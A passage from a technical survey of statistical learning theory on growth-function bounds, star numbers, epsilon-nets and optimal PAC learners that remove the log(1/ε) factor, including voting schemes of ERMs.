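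Formulas that use only "for all" are no harder than those that use only "there exists". For example, a robust classifier might accept x only if f_a(y) ≥ 0 for every y within distance r of x. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 turns this condition into "there exists a y within distance r with f_a(y) < 0" and leaves the growth function unchanged. Formulas are harder when the two kinds of quantifier alternate, as they do if people respond strategically to a robust classifier. Each person then looks for a reachable point such that f_a(y) ≥ 0 for every y within distance r of it, and no finite list of values can confirm that condition.

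Filmus and colleagues expect the dependence on F to be far from optimal for learning, because it comes from a general theorem about cells. The bound is most informative when a formula has few variables but a high degree. For example, raising the degree q of a polynomial with a fixed number of terms does not increase the format, and the bound grows only with log q.

### Sigmoid networks

The *sigmoid* function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is a smooth version of a threshold. To describe a network of sigmoid units by an existential formula, we introduce three quantified variables for each unit, namely u for minus its weighted sum, q = exp u, and its output z, with z(1 + q) = 1. For a network with l inputs, W weights and N units, the formula has format γ = l + W + 4N. Its degree is D = 5N + 1, since each unit contributes two equations of degree 2 and one exponential, and the final sign condition adds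 1. For the ten-layer network with 91,001 weights and 901 units, γ is 94,705 and log D is about 12, so the general bound depends almost entirely on γ.

In 1997, Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre had already proved a much more concrete bound of O(W²·N²) on the VC dimension of these networks. Filmus and colleagues credit them with an early use of Pfaffian methods in learning theory.

This order comes from counting the corners where W surfaces meet in weight space. The surfaces may come from W different inputs, each with its own N exponentials, so the equations for a corner can contain q = W·N exponentials. By a theorem of Khovanskii, such a system has at most 2^(q²/2) isolated solutions, up to smaller factors, so log C is of order W²·N². The number of ways to choose the surfaces is still on the order of m^W, so the exponent of m in the growth-function bound is still W.

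For the ten-layer network, W²·N² is about 6.7·10¹⁵, compared with an upper bound of 10.6 million for the same network with ReLU units. The true difference is probably not that large. The best construction for sigmoid networks, by Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag, has VC dimension of order W², which leaves a factor of N² between the lower and upper bounds.

### Explicit bounds for all formulas with exp

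Until 2026, alternating quantifiers were an obstacle to explicit bounds. Wilkie had proved that every formula with exp is equivalent to an existential one, but nobody knew how to bound the format and degree of the existential formula (Harrison-Migochi and McCulloch, 2025, *Sharp o-minimality and lattice point counting*).

Recent work on *sharply o-minimal* structures removes this obstacle. In these structures every definable set has a format and a degree, which grow in a controlled way under logical operations. The number of pieces in a subset of the line with format F and degree D is at most a polynomial in D that depends only on F. In April 2026, *Analytically generated sharply o-minimal structures* (Carmon, 2026) still described restricted Pfaffian functions as the source of all known examples among structures built from analytic functions on bounded domains. In September, *Logarithmic-exponential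 preparation in sharply o-minimal structures* (Binyamini, Carmon and Novikov, 2026) proved that the real numbers with the full exponential function also form a sharply o-minimal structure. The theorem includes a cell decomposition in which the number of cells and their degrees are polynomial in D for fixed F.

This should make the growth bound explicit for every formula with exp, whatever its quantifiers. Neither Binyamini and colleagues nor Filmus and colleagues state this consequence, but it follows from Johnson and Laskowski's proof. That proof needs a cell decomposition, which is now available without restricting exp to an interval, and control over the new formulas that arise at each step. *Complex cells in sharply o-minimal structures* (Binyamini, Carmon and Novikov, March 2026) provides this control. It states that a formula built from sets of bounded format defines a set whose format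 stays bounded and whose degree grows at most polynomially. This gives Π(m) ≤ D^(γ′(F))·m^k for some function γ′, so the VC dimension is O(log D) for fixed F, as in the existential case.

One could also convert the formula to an existential one first and then use the older theorem. This is much worse, because the number of variables in the conversion theorem of Binyamini and colleagues can grow polynomially with D. The format would then depend on D as well, and γ(F) could become enormous.

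The table compares the explicit bounds up to constant factors. Its last column shows how small ε must be for k·log(1/ε) to exceed log C.

| Class | log C | k·log(1/ε) exceeds log C for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic class, polynomial conditions without quantifiers | k²·l·log D | D^(−k·l) |
| Strategic class, existential formulas with exp | γ(F)·log D | D^(−γ(F)/k) |
| Any formula with exp | γ′(F)·log D | D^(−γ′(F)/k) |
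| Sigmoid network with k = W weights | W²·N² | 2^(−W·N²) |

Even for a sigmoid network with nine weights and three units, the last threshold is 2^(−81). At any practical error rate, these bounds depend mainly on log C and much less on the exponent k.

### Periodic functions and integers

None of these methods covers the sine function on the whole line. The set of points y with |sin y| ≤ 0.1 consists of infinitely many separate intervals, so no structure containing it is o-minimal. With sine we can also define the integers as the solutions of sin(πx) = 0, and a short formula can then reproduce the jump from VC dimension 1 to infinity.

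In the example of Filmus and colleagues, a hypothesis has one integer parameter a and accepts the point b + {√2·a·b} for every nonzero integer b, where the braces denote the fractional part. Because √2 is irrational, no two values of a give the same point, so d = 1. If people can move up to a fixed distance r < 1/2, someone at the midpoint b + 1/2 can reach an accepted point when {√2·a·b} is within r of 1/2. If the integers b₁, …, b_n grow fast enough, we can choose a so that any given subset of these fractional parts falls within that range and the rest fall outside it. The strategic class therefore shatters the n midpoints, for every n.

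A formula without quantifiers can include periodic functions of the input alone, since they are constants once the input is fixed. In a strategic class, the formula quantifies over a point y, so sin y varies even when the input is fixed. Sine is still acceptable on a bounded interval, and the theorem of Binyamini and colleagues allows it on [0, 1] alongside the full exponential.

Integrals can also produce functions that no formula with exp can define, such as the error function. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ and μ′, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is (μ − μ′)²/2, but the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, requires the error function. This function is still Pfaffian on the whole line, because its derivative is a multiple of exp(−x²), whose own derivative is −2x·exp(−x²). Filmus and colleagues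 extend their bound for existential formulas to all functions that are Pfaffian on the whole line, so it also covers reachable sets defined by this distance.

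## When empirical risk minimisation pays the log(1/ε) factor

Every growth bound Π(m) ≤ C·m^k leads to a term of order k·log(1/ε)/ε in the sample size for realizable ERM. For some classes every ERM succeeds with fewer examples, while for others some ERM needs that many. Two classes can differ in this way even when their growth functions are identical.

### Two classes with the same growth function

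Each hypothesis in the class of *single points* gives the label 1 to at most one point of an infinite set. Like the class of thresholds on the line, this class has VC dimension 1 and produces exactly m + 1 labelings on any m distinct points. Any bound that uses only the growth function therefore gives the same sample size for both classes.

For thresholds, the direct bound of 2e^(−εm) on the failure probability shows that every ERM succeeds with (1/ε)·ln(2/δ) examples, without a logarithm of ε.

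For single points, suppose the true rule labels everything 0 and the distribution is uniform on N points, where N is the largest whole number below 1/ε. Each point has probability 1/N, which is just above ε. If a point is missing from the sample, the hypothesis that labels only that point 1 fits all the examples and has error 1/N. An ERM that returns such a hypothesis whenever one exists fails until the sample contains all N points.

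Counting the examples this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem. When j points are still missing, the next example is one of them with probability j/N, so the average wait for a new point is N/j examples. The average total is

N·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) > N·ln N.

The individual waits are independent, and the variance of their sum is below N²·π²/6. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sum is below N(ln N − 1.82) with probability at most 1/2. With fewer examples than that, this ERM fails at least half the time. It therefore needs about (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples even for low confidence.

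The table gives the sample sizes for δ = 0.01. Those for thresholds are sufficient for every distribution, while those for single points are exactly what this ERM requires on the uniform distribution.

| ε | Thresholds, every ERM | Single points, bad ERM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 530 | 906 |
| 0.001 | 5,299 | 11,490 |

The gap is modest because at 99% confidence the term ln(1/δ) makes up much of both numbers. At 50% confidence and ε = 0.001, thresholds need at most 1,387 examples and the bad ERM for single points needs about 7,300.

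The second argument extends to the class of all sets of at most k points, which has VC dimension k. Let N be the largest whole number below k/ε, and let the ERM give the label 1 to k missing points whenever there are that many. Its error is then k/N, which is above ε. The average number of examples until fewer than k points are missing is

N·(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N) ≥ N·ln(N/k),

and the variance is at most 2N²/k. By Chebyshev's inequality again, the ERM fails at least half the time with fewer than N(ln(N/k) − 2/√k) examples, which is about (k/ε)·ln(1/ε) for small ε. This matches the order of the general upper bound for ERM, so for this class the whole term k·log(1/ε) is a real cost.

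### The star number

The bad ERM for single points relies on there being many hypotheses that each differ from the true rule at only one point, so each example rules out at most one of them. The *star number* σ of a class is the largest n for which there are n points and a hypothesis h such that, for each of the points, some hypothesis differs from h at that point and agrees with h at the other n − 1. If there is no largest n, σ is infinite. The name comes from drawing h in the centre and joining it to its n neighbours.

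Thresholds have star number σ = 2. Two points labelled 0, 1 form the centre of a star, because changing either label gives 1, 1 or 0, 0, which thresholds also produce. With three points, whatever the starting labels, changing some single label puts a 1 before a 0, which no threshold allows. Single points have an infinite star number, with the all-0 hypothesis at the centre. So do intervals and half-planes, because a short interval can contain any one of n points and no other, and a half-plane can cut off any one of n points on a circle. In general σ ≥ d, because on a shattered set we can change any label by itself.

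Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, bounds the error of the worst ERM in terms of d and σ. Written as a sample size, the upper bound is of order

(d·log(min{σ/d, 1/ε}) + log(1/δ))/ε,

where the first logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller than 1. For an infinite star number, this is the usual bound with d·log(1/ε). For a finite one, the logarithm stops growing once 1/ε exceeds σ/d.

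To see how σ enters, we split the sample in half and bound the probability that a fresh point falls in the region where hypotheses that fit the first half still disagree. We add the fresh point to the m/2 examples in the first half and count how many of these m/2 + 1 points would lie in the region of disagreement left by the other m/2. For each such point, some hypothesis agrees with the true rule on all the others and differs from it there. These points form a star around the true rule, so there are at most σ of them. Each of the m/2 + 1 points is equally likely to be the fresh one, so the region has an average probability of at most σ/(m/2 + 1).

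At most about σ examples from the second half therefore fall into the region, which also contains all errors of an ERM. If N examples fall into it, the classical bound limits the fraction of the region that the ERM mislabels to order (d/N)·log(N/d). The region has probability about 2N/m, so the ERM's error rate is at most of order (d/m)·log(N/d), with N at most about σ. Hanneke's full proof replaces the average with a bound that holds with high probability.

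The theorem is useful for its dependence on ε, but its constants are large. For thresholds with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, its explicit version gives a bound of about 9,100 examples, compared with 106 from the direct argument and 726 from the classical bound.

In the other direction, Hanneke shows that for some distribution and some true rule the worst ERM needs on the order of

(d + log(min{σ, 1/ε}) + log(1/δ))/ε

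examples. The middle term is the coupon collector's argument applied to the points of a star. If σ is smaller than 1/ε, all but one of the points get probability ε and the last one gets the rest.

For a fixed class and a fixed δ, these two bounds determine the dependence on ε. The worst-case error of ERM falls like 1/m if the star number σ is finite and like (log m)/m if it is infinite. When σ is infinite, the bounds still differ because the upper bound contains the product d·log(1/ε) and the lower bound contains only the sum d + log(1/ε).

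No formula in d and σ alone can close this gap, because different classes attain its two ends. The class of sets of at most d points needs the product. Hanneke and Yang, who introduced the star number, give a class that attains the sum in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014). It contains every subset of d fixed points and single points from elsewhere. A union bound over the 2^d subsets contributes d bits, and the single points contribute one log(1/ε). The growth function gives the right answer for this class, since it is at most 2^d + m and so has exponent 1 and log C of about d. Hanneke leaves open which classes allow every ERM to reach the optimal order d + log(1/δ).

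Growth-function bounds overestimate the number of examples ERM needs for classes such as k separate lines with one threshold on each. This class has VC dimension k and star number 2k. Its growth function is (m/k + 1)^k when m is a multiple of k. For m ≥ k, this lies between (m/k)^k and (em/k)^k, as does the growth function of the class of sets of at most k points. Yet every ERM needs only on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/ε examples, by Hanneke's upper bound.

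An infinite star number also does not make every true rule hard. For intervals, the large stars all have a centre that labels all n points 0. If the true interval has probability at least ε/2, the sample of m examples contains a positive one except with probability at most e^(−εm/2). The learned interval then overlaps the true one, so an error above ε requires an error above ε/2 at one of the two ends. This can happen only if one of four strips, one inside and one outside each endpoint, contains no examples. The total failure probability is at most 5e^(−εm/2), so (2/ε)·ln(5/δ) examples are enough for every ERM. Intervals therefore need the log(1/ε) factor only when the true interval has probability below ε/2, in which case labeling everything 0 would also have error below ε/2.

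With noisy labels, a good choice of learner no longer removes the logarithm. Hanneke proves that if the true rule belongs to the class and each label is wrong with a probability bounded away from 1/2, the worst-case excess error of the best possible learner falls like 1/m when σ is finite and like (log m)/m otherwise. In the case of single points, a label 1 may now be an error, so the learner must see each of about 1/ε points often enough to tell a true 1 from a run of wrong labels. Avoiding this mistake on all of the points at once takes on the order of log(1/ε) examples of each.

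### What no learner can avoid

In the realizable setting, every learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case, even if it can output functions outside the class. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved this in 1989.

For the term d, take d ≥ 2 points that the class shatters and assume ε ≤ 1/8. Let d − 1 of them be rare, with a total probability of 8ε divided equally, and let the last point have the remaining probability. Choose the true labels by fair coin flips, which is possible because the class produces every labeling. Among m examples there are on average 8εm rare ones, so if m ≤ (d − 1)/(16ε), the sample misses at least half of the rare points on average. The learner has no information about a missing point's label and gets it wrong with probability 1/2. Its average error is therefore at least 8ε·(1/2)·(1/2) = 2ε. Since the error on the rare points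 is at most 8ε, it exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7. This probability is an average over all labelings, so it is at least 1/7 for some fixed labeling.

The log(1/δ) term comes from the chance that the sample misses a point the learner needs to see. Any class with at least three hypotheses contains two that agree at one point and disagree at another. If the second point has probability slightly above ε and the first has the rest, the sample misses the second point with probability about (1 − ε)^m. The learner must then guess, and for one of the two hypotheses it guesses wrong at least half the time. To keep the failure probability below δ, it needs about (1/ε)·ln(1/(2δ)) examples.

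Both arguments work because the learner lacks information about the labels. In the coupon collector's argument, the learner also hasn't seen the labels of the missing points, but it makes no mistake if it labels them all 0. This is why the lower bound that holds for every learner has no log(1/ε) factor.

### Hand-picked examples and ε-nets

The bad ERM for single points needs so many examples partly because a random sample contains repeats. If we could choose the examples by hand, N would be enough, one for each point. This case alone does not show whether choosing the examples well always removes the logarithm.

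Whether empirical risk minimisation (ERM) needs the log(1/ε) factor depends on how small an ε-net can be when the regions are the sets on which a hypothesis disagrees with the true rule. If the examples miss a region of probability at least ε, they do not form an ε-net, and a bad ERM returns the hypothesis for that region, whose error is at least ε. A lower bound on the size of the smallest ε-net is therefore a lower bound on the number of examples the worst ERM needs, even when the examples are chosen as well as possible. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for ERMs*, use this connection to classify all hypothesis classes by the worst ERM's excess error on n hand-picked examples. If σ is finite, this error is zero for all large enough n. For thresholds, for instance, the two data points on either side of the boundary determine all the other labels. If σ is infinite and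 d is finite, the error is between order 1/n and order (log n)/n. Some classes reach each end of this range, and it is open which rates in between are possible.

For families of VC dimension 1, there is always an ε-net with about 1/ε points. For larger VC dimensions the logarithm can be necessary. János Komlós, János Pach and Gerhard Woeginger determined the constant almost exactly in 1992, as Pach and Tardos (2010) recount in *Tight lower bounds for the size of epsilon-nets*. For d ≥ 2 and small ε, the smallest size that suffices for every family of VC dimension d is between

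(d − 2 + 1/(d + 2))·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε) and d·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε),

up to lower-order terms. For d = 10, the two coefficients are 8.08 and 10.

These lower bounds came from random constructions. Half-planes, disks and half-spaces in three dimensions have ε-nets of order 1/ε, and researchers long expected the same of other families from ordinary geometry. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, Boris Aronov, Esther Ezra and Micha Sharir proved an upper bound of order (1/ε)·log log(1/ε). In 2010, Noga Alon found the first geometric families that need more than order 1/ε points, though only by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Pach and Tardos then proved that half-spaces in four dimensions can need on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) points, and that the upper bound for rectangles is optimal.

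Their proof for half-spaces uses a set of N points and a family of regions with r points each, such that any subset with more than half of the points contains a whole region. For ε = r/N, every ε-net therefore has at least N/2 = r/(2ε) points, because any smaller set misses a whole region. A random half of the points contains a given region with probability of about 2^(−r). Because the growth function is polynomial, there are only N^c regions, so some region is likely to lie inside the random half only if r is at most about c·log N. The logarithm in the lower bound comes from this limit on r.

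Pach and Tardos construct the regions from rectangles in the plane, then convert them to half-spaces using the method that Csikós and colleagues later used for unions. The construction has N = 3(r − 1)·4^(3r−5) points. For r = 5 this is about 12.6 million points, with ε of about 4·10^(−7), and every ε-net has at least 2.5/ε points. The construction does force a logarithmic factor, but even at this tiny error rate it guarantees a factor of only 2.5.

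Kupavskii and colleagues extended the lower bound to half-spaces in l ≥ 4 dimensions, where it is of order (l/ε)·log(1/ε). They also showed that the *shallow-cell complexity*, a finer count than the growth function that includes only labelings with few ones, determines when smaller ε-nets must exist. Suppose that, from any m points, the regions cut off at most m·f(m)·j^c distinct subsets of size at most j, for some constant c. Then there are ε-nets of order (1/ε)·log f(1/ε), and no better bound is possible for general families with this property. Half-planes cut off only on the order of m·j such subsets, so f is constant and the logarithm disappears.

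The case of straight lines in the plane remained open until August 2026, when Hoshen and Samotij (2026), in *Optimal lower bounds for epsilon-nets for lines in the plane*, proved that ε-nets for lines can also require on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) points. Earlier lower bounds had only the square root of the logarithm. The proof starts with a square grid of N points and lines that each contain on the order of log N of them, and keeps each point with probability 1/2. Any small set of points misses many lines, which are spread evenly over the grid. The set can be an ε-net only if every missed line loses unusually many points in the random selection. This is so unlikely that the probability remains small after a union bound over all small sets. An earlier version of the proof lost a factor of log log(1/ε), and OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the averaging argument that removed this loss.

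For learning, this means that the class of lines, where a point has label 1 if it lies on the line, has an ERM that performs badly whichever examples it is given. If the true line misses all N points, this ERM needs on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/ε) examples, although d is only 2.

### Bad, random and well-chosen ERMs

All these lower bounds concern the worst ERM. For the class of single points, the ERM that labels everything 0 unless the sample contains a positive example needs only (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples. It can fail only if the positive point has probability above ε and never appears in the sample.

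An ERM that chooses at random among the hypotheses that fit the data can still need the log(1/ε) factor. Suppose the input set consists of only the N points of the coupon collector's argument, and j of them are missing from the sample. Then j + 1 hypotheses fit the data, and all but one of them have error above ε. An ERM that picks one of them uniformly at random fails with probability j/(j + 1), which is at least 1/2 until every point has appeared. If we add a million inputs of probability zero, the same ERM nearly always picks a hypothesis with error at most ε, so its performance depends on inputs that never occur.

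Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proves a similar result when each example is a list of up to T inputs with their labels, and a prediction is correct only if it gets every label in the list right. Each hypothesis selects at most one point from each of d blocks, so the VC dimension is d. For some distribution, the uniformly random ERM needs on the order of d·log(T)/ε examples, while the best learner needs a number that does not depend on T. The extra logarithm depends on the list length instead of the accuracy, but it has the same cause, which is that too many of the hypotheses that fit the data are bad.

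For some classes, the log(1/ε) factor is unavoidable for any *proper* learner, meaning one that always outputs a member of the class. Take N + 1 points, and let the class contain, for each point, the hypothesis that labels only that point 1. Choose the true point at random, and let the distribution be uniform on the other N, so that all examples have label 0. If j of those N points are missing from the sample, the true point is equally likely to be any of the j + 1 unseen points. A proper learner must choose one point, and its error is 1/N unless it chooses the true one. It therefore fails with probability at least 1/2 until all N points have appeared, so every proper learner needs about (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples. An improper learner can output the all-0 hypothesis, which is outside the class and has zero error.

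In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) showed that, under general conditions on the class, some proper learner achieves the optimal dependence on ε exactly when the class's *dual Helly number* is finite. This is the smallest n such that every collection of labeled examples that no hypothesis fits has a subset of at most n examples that no hypothesis fits. For the class just described it is N + 1, because a list of zeros rules out every hypothesis only if it includes all N + 1 of them. Adding the all-0 hypothesis reduces it to 2.

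For finite samples from half-spaces in l dimensions, the corresponding number is l + 2. Bousquet and colleagues show that the support vector machine, which picks the separating plane with the largest distance to the examples, is an optimal proper learner for half-spaces and is fast to compute. Hanneke and colleagues show that l + 1 well-chosen examples are enough for the same rule to classify an entire separable data set correctly, whereas the worst ERM for half-spaces in two or more dimensions still has an error of at least order 1/n after n well-chosen examples.

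### Fixed distributions

In the coupon collector's argument, the distribution depends on ε. For any fixed N, the bad ERM has error zero once all N points have appeared, so on that distribution its error soon falls much faster than 1/m. If the distribution is uniform on [0, 1], single points have probability zero, so no ERM has positive error.

A *universal rate* describes how quickly the expected error falls as m grows for a fixed distribution, with constants that may depend on that distribution. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024), Hanneke and Xu found four possible rates for the worst ERM in the realizable setting. The table compares them with the worst-case rates, for which the distribution may change with m. The examples are from their later paper, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025).

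| Class | Distribution may change with m | Fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three hypotheses | 1/m | exponential |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1/m | 1/m |
| Single whole numbers | (log m)/m | (log m)/m |
| Infinite VC dimension | no guarantee | arbitrarily slow |

A single distribution can thus force the logarithmic factor for single points at infinitely many sample sizes. Divide the whole numbers into blocks, where block j has total probability 2^(−j) spread evenly over N_j = 2^(2^j) points, and let the true rule label everything 0. Collecting all the points of block j takes about m = 2^j·N_j·ln N_j examples. Shortly before that, a bad ERM can still choose a missing point of probability 1/(2^j·N_j) = (ln N_j)/m. Since 2^j is tiny compared with N_j, ln N_j is close to ln m, so the error is about (ln m)/m near the sample size m for each block.

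Hanneke and Xu prove that empirical risk minimisation has the universal rate (log m)/m on a class of finite VC dimension exactly when the class has an infinite *star-eluder sequence*. In such a sequence, stars of every size follow one another around the same true rule, and the hypotheses in each star agree with that rule on all the earlier points. The fixed distribution has to contain all of these stars. An infinite star number does not guarantee that such a sequence exists.

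This distinction disappears in the agnostic setting. Hanneke and Xu show that for every infinite class of finite VC dimension, the excess error of every ERM on a fixed distribution falls faster than 1/√m, and that no faster rate holds for all distributions. Thresholds and single points therefore have the same universal rate in the agnostic setting, although their rates differ by a logarithm in the realizable setting.

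## Learners and settings that avoid the log(1/ε) factor

In the realizable setting, some ERMs need on the order of (d/ε)·log(1/ε) examples, while the best learner needs only (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The known learners that achieve the smaller number for every class may output functions outside the class, and most of them take a vote among several ERMs. In the agnostic setting, every ERM avoids the factor, because estimating error rates from noisy labels already takes more examples than the logarithm would add.

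### The one-inclusion predictor

David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a learner whose expected error is at most d/(m + 1). It predicts one label at a time, using a graph built from the m sample points and the new point. The vertices of this *one-inclusion graph* are the labelings that the class gives to these m + 1 points, and an edge joins two labelings if they differ at exactly one point.

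If the examples do not determine the new point's label, exactly two labelings in the graph agree with the examples, and an edge joins them. The learner has given every edge a direction in advance, and it predicts the new point's label using the labeling the edge points to. It makes a mistake exactly when the edge points away from the true labeling.

The directions depend only on the m + 1 points, not on which one is new. The points are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the new one. The expected error is therefore at most D/(m + 1), where D is the largest number of edges that point away from any one labeling. The remaining step is to choose the directions so that D ≤ d.

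This is possible because a graph with V labelings has at most d·V edges. The proof splits the labelings as in the proof of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Set one point x aside. Let V′ be the number of labelings of the other points, and V″ the number of those that occur with both labels at x, so that V = V′ + V″. Exactly V″ edges change the label at x. Every other edge also joins two of the V′ labelings, and if it occurs with both labels at x, it joins two of the V″ labelings as well. By induction, the number of edges is at most

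d·V′ + (d − 1)·V″ + V″ = d·V.

The same bound holds for every subset of the labelings. Hall's theorem on matchings then lets us assign each edge to one of its two ends so that no labeling receives more than d edges. Directing each edge away from its assigned end gives D ≤ d.

For rectangles (d = 4), 79 examples bring the expected error down to 5%. For single points, the graph is a star with the all-0 labeling at its centre. If all edges point to the centre, the learner labels every unseen point 0, as the well-chosen ERM does.

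A low expected error does not guarantee a low error with high confidence. Markov's inequality bounds the error by d/((m + 1)δ) with probability 1 − δ, so 99% confidence would take 100 times as many examples. Haussler and his co-authors reduced the number of examples to (d/ε)·log(1/δ) by running the predictor on separate parts of the sample, but this still multiplies d by log(1/δ) instead of adding them. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the predictor itself always has the optimal order. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted this. For every class with finite VC dimension and infinite star number on a countable set, it gives directions for the graph's edges that keep the expected error at order d/m but do no better than Markov's inequality at high confidence.

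The idea is easiest to see with rules that label at most one point 1. Let the distribution be uniform on 1, …, 2m, let the true rule label everything 0, and suppose that the sample contains m different numbers. Dividing the sample's sum by 2m + 1 leaves one of 2m + 1 remainders, so some remainder a occurs for at least 1/(2m + 1) of the possible samples. Call those samples bad. After a bad sample, let the predictor label every unseen number 1, so its error is 1/2. If adding x to one bad sample and y to another gives the same m + 1 numbers, then x = y, because both samples' sums leave remainder a, and so the two samples are the same. At most one edge in the graph for each set of m + 1 numbers therefore points away from the all-0 labeling. This keeps the expected error within the bound, even though the error is 1/2 with probability about 1/(2m).

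*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) fixes this defect by taking a majority vote of about m/4 one-inclusion predictors, trained on increasingly long prefixes of the sample. It proves that the vote has error of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ.

### How a vote of ERMs removes the logarithm

Hans Simon had the key idea for voting with ERMs in 2015. Suppose a hypothesis h₁ has true error p, and we train an ERM h₂ on m fresh examples. About pm of these examples fall in the region where h₁ is wrong, and h₂ labels all of them correctly. By the classical bound, the fraction of this region on which h₂ is also wrong is at most about

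(2/(pm))·(d·log(2e·pm/d) + log(2/δ)).

Multiplying by p gives the probability that both are wrong on a new point:

(2/m)·(d·log(2e·pm/d) + log(2/δ)).

The logarithm now contains pm/d instead of m/d. If h₁ is also an ERM, pm/d is of order log(m/d), so only a log log remains. A majority vote of 2K − 1 classifiers fails only where at least K are wrong, so Simon repeated the step for K classifiers trained on separate samples, which leaves a K-fold iterated logarithm. But the constant in his bound grows like 4^K·√K, so increasing K could not remove the last slowly growing factor.

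If p were already of order d/m, the logarithm would be a constant. Hanneke turned this observation into an induction on the sample size. His algorithm divides the sample into four quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ and calls itself three times on S₀. Call i adds the two quarters other than S₀ and S_i to each of its training sets. Let h_i be the majority vote of the classifiers from call i. h_i is independent of S_i, while every classifier g from the other two calls fits S_i.

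By the induction hypothesis, h_i has error at most c·(d + log(1/δ))/m, up to a constant factor. Simon's argument, with h_i in place of h₁ and g in place of h₂, then bounds the probability that both are wrong by

(c′/m)·(d·log c + log(1/δ))

for some constant c′. This is the step in which log(m/d) becomes log c. Wherever the overall vote is wrong, at least one of the three h_i is wrong, and so are at least a quarter of the classifiers from the other two calls. A random pair (h_i, g) is then wrong with probability at least 1/12, so the error of the vote is at most 12 times the bound above. Since c grows faster than 12c′·log c, a large enough c completes the induction. Hanneke takes c = 1800 and proves an error of at most

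1800·(d + ln(18/δ))/(m + 1).

This settles the order of growth but does not show an advantage at realistic sample sizes. The classical bound for a single ERM, 2(d·log(2em/d) + log(2/δ))/m, is smaller than the vote's proven bound unless m exceeds about 10^270 times d. Both the vote and the ERM may perform much better than their bounds.

### Fewer and smaller ERM calls

For a sample of size m = 4^r, Hanneke's algorithm calls the ERM 3^r times, or about m^0.79, each time on about two thirds of the sample. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that *bagging*, a much older method introduced by Leo Breiman in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging draws random samples from the data with replacement, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. It needs only about 18·ln(2m/δ) classifiers.

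Even a majority vote of three ERMs is enough to avoid the log(1/ε) factor. The learner splits the data into three equal parts, trains one ERM on each with the same deterministic rule, and takes the majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that its expected error is of order d/m, and conjectured that it is also optimal at high confidence. Their high-confidence bound had an extra log log factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, bounding the error by 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/m.

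The simplest case of their argument bounds the expected error. Let p(x) be the probability that an ERM trained on one third of the data is wrong at x. Any two of the three ERMs are independent, so both are wrong at x with probability p(x)². The vote fails only where at least two are wrong, so its expected error is at most three times the average of p(x)².

Now consider the region G where p(x) exceeds some value a. Within G, the average error of the ERM is above a. By the classical bound, a third of the data can then contain at most on the order of (d/a)·ln(e/a) examples from G, apart from confidence terms. The probability of G is therefore at most of order (d/(am))·ln(e/a). To average p(x)², we multiply this probability by 2a and integrate over a. The factor a cancels the 1/a and leaves

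(d/m)·∫₀¹ ln(e/a) da = 2d/m,

up to a constant. For a single ERM, we would average p(x) itself. The factor 1/a would remain, and the integral would grow with m.

To get high confidence, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound the probability that two ERMs are both wrong on about ln(1/δ) new points at once. Rawal first found a longer proof, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro then helped the two of them find the short one.

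In the class of single points, the majority vote of three ERMs labels a point 1 only if at least two of them do. If the true rule labels everything 0, a bad ERM labels one point missing from its sample as 1, and the vote errs only if two ERMs do this for the same point. The vote can output the all-0 hypothesis even if the class does not contain it. This is how voting avoids the log(1/ε) factor that every proper learner needs for some classes.

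Training on most of the data can be slow. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) gives a learner that calls the ERM on only 550d examples at a time, however large m is. The learner draws large subsamples, on the order of log m of them, and runs a boosting algorithm on each. Boosting repeatedly calls the ERM on a few examples from the subsample, then gives more weight to the examples in the subsample that the returned hypothesis mislabels. The learner picks one hypothesis at random from each run and predicts by majority vote. For one distribution in the plane, with the perceptron algorithm as the ERM, bagging takes on the order of m² operations, while this method takes on the order of m·log² m.

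The table compares the learners, leaving out constant factors in the error. The call counts in brackets are for m = 16,384 and δ = 0.01.

| Learner | Error with probability 1 − δ | ERM calls | Examples per call | Output always in the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ERM | (d·log(m/d) + log(1/δ))/m | 1 | m | yes |
| One-inclusion predictor | d/(mδ) | none | – | no |
| Hanneke | (d + log(1/δ))/m | m^0.79 (2,187) | 2m/3 | no |
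| Bagging, Larsen | (d + log(1/δ))/m | 18·ln(2m/δ) (271) | 0.02m to m | no |
| Majority of three | (d + log(1/δ))/m | 3 | m/3 | no |
| Høgsgaard | (d + log(1/δ))/m | of order log(m/δ)², at most | 550d | no |

These learners can also remove the logarithm from bounds for related problems. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) considers learners that must succeed even if the distribution changes by a limited amount after training. The worst-case error is an increasing function of the ordinary error, so an optimal learner for the ordinary realizable problem also gives a bound without the logarithm for the robust one.

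### Information about the sample

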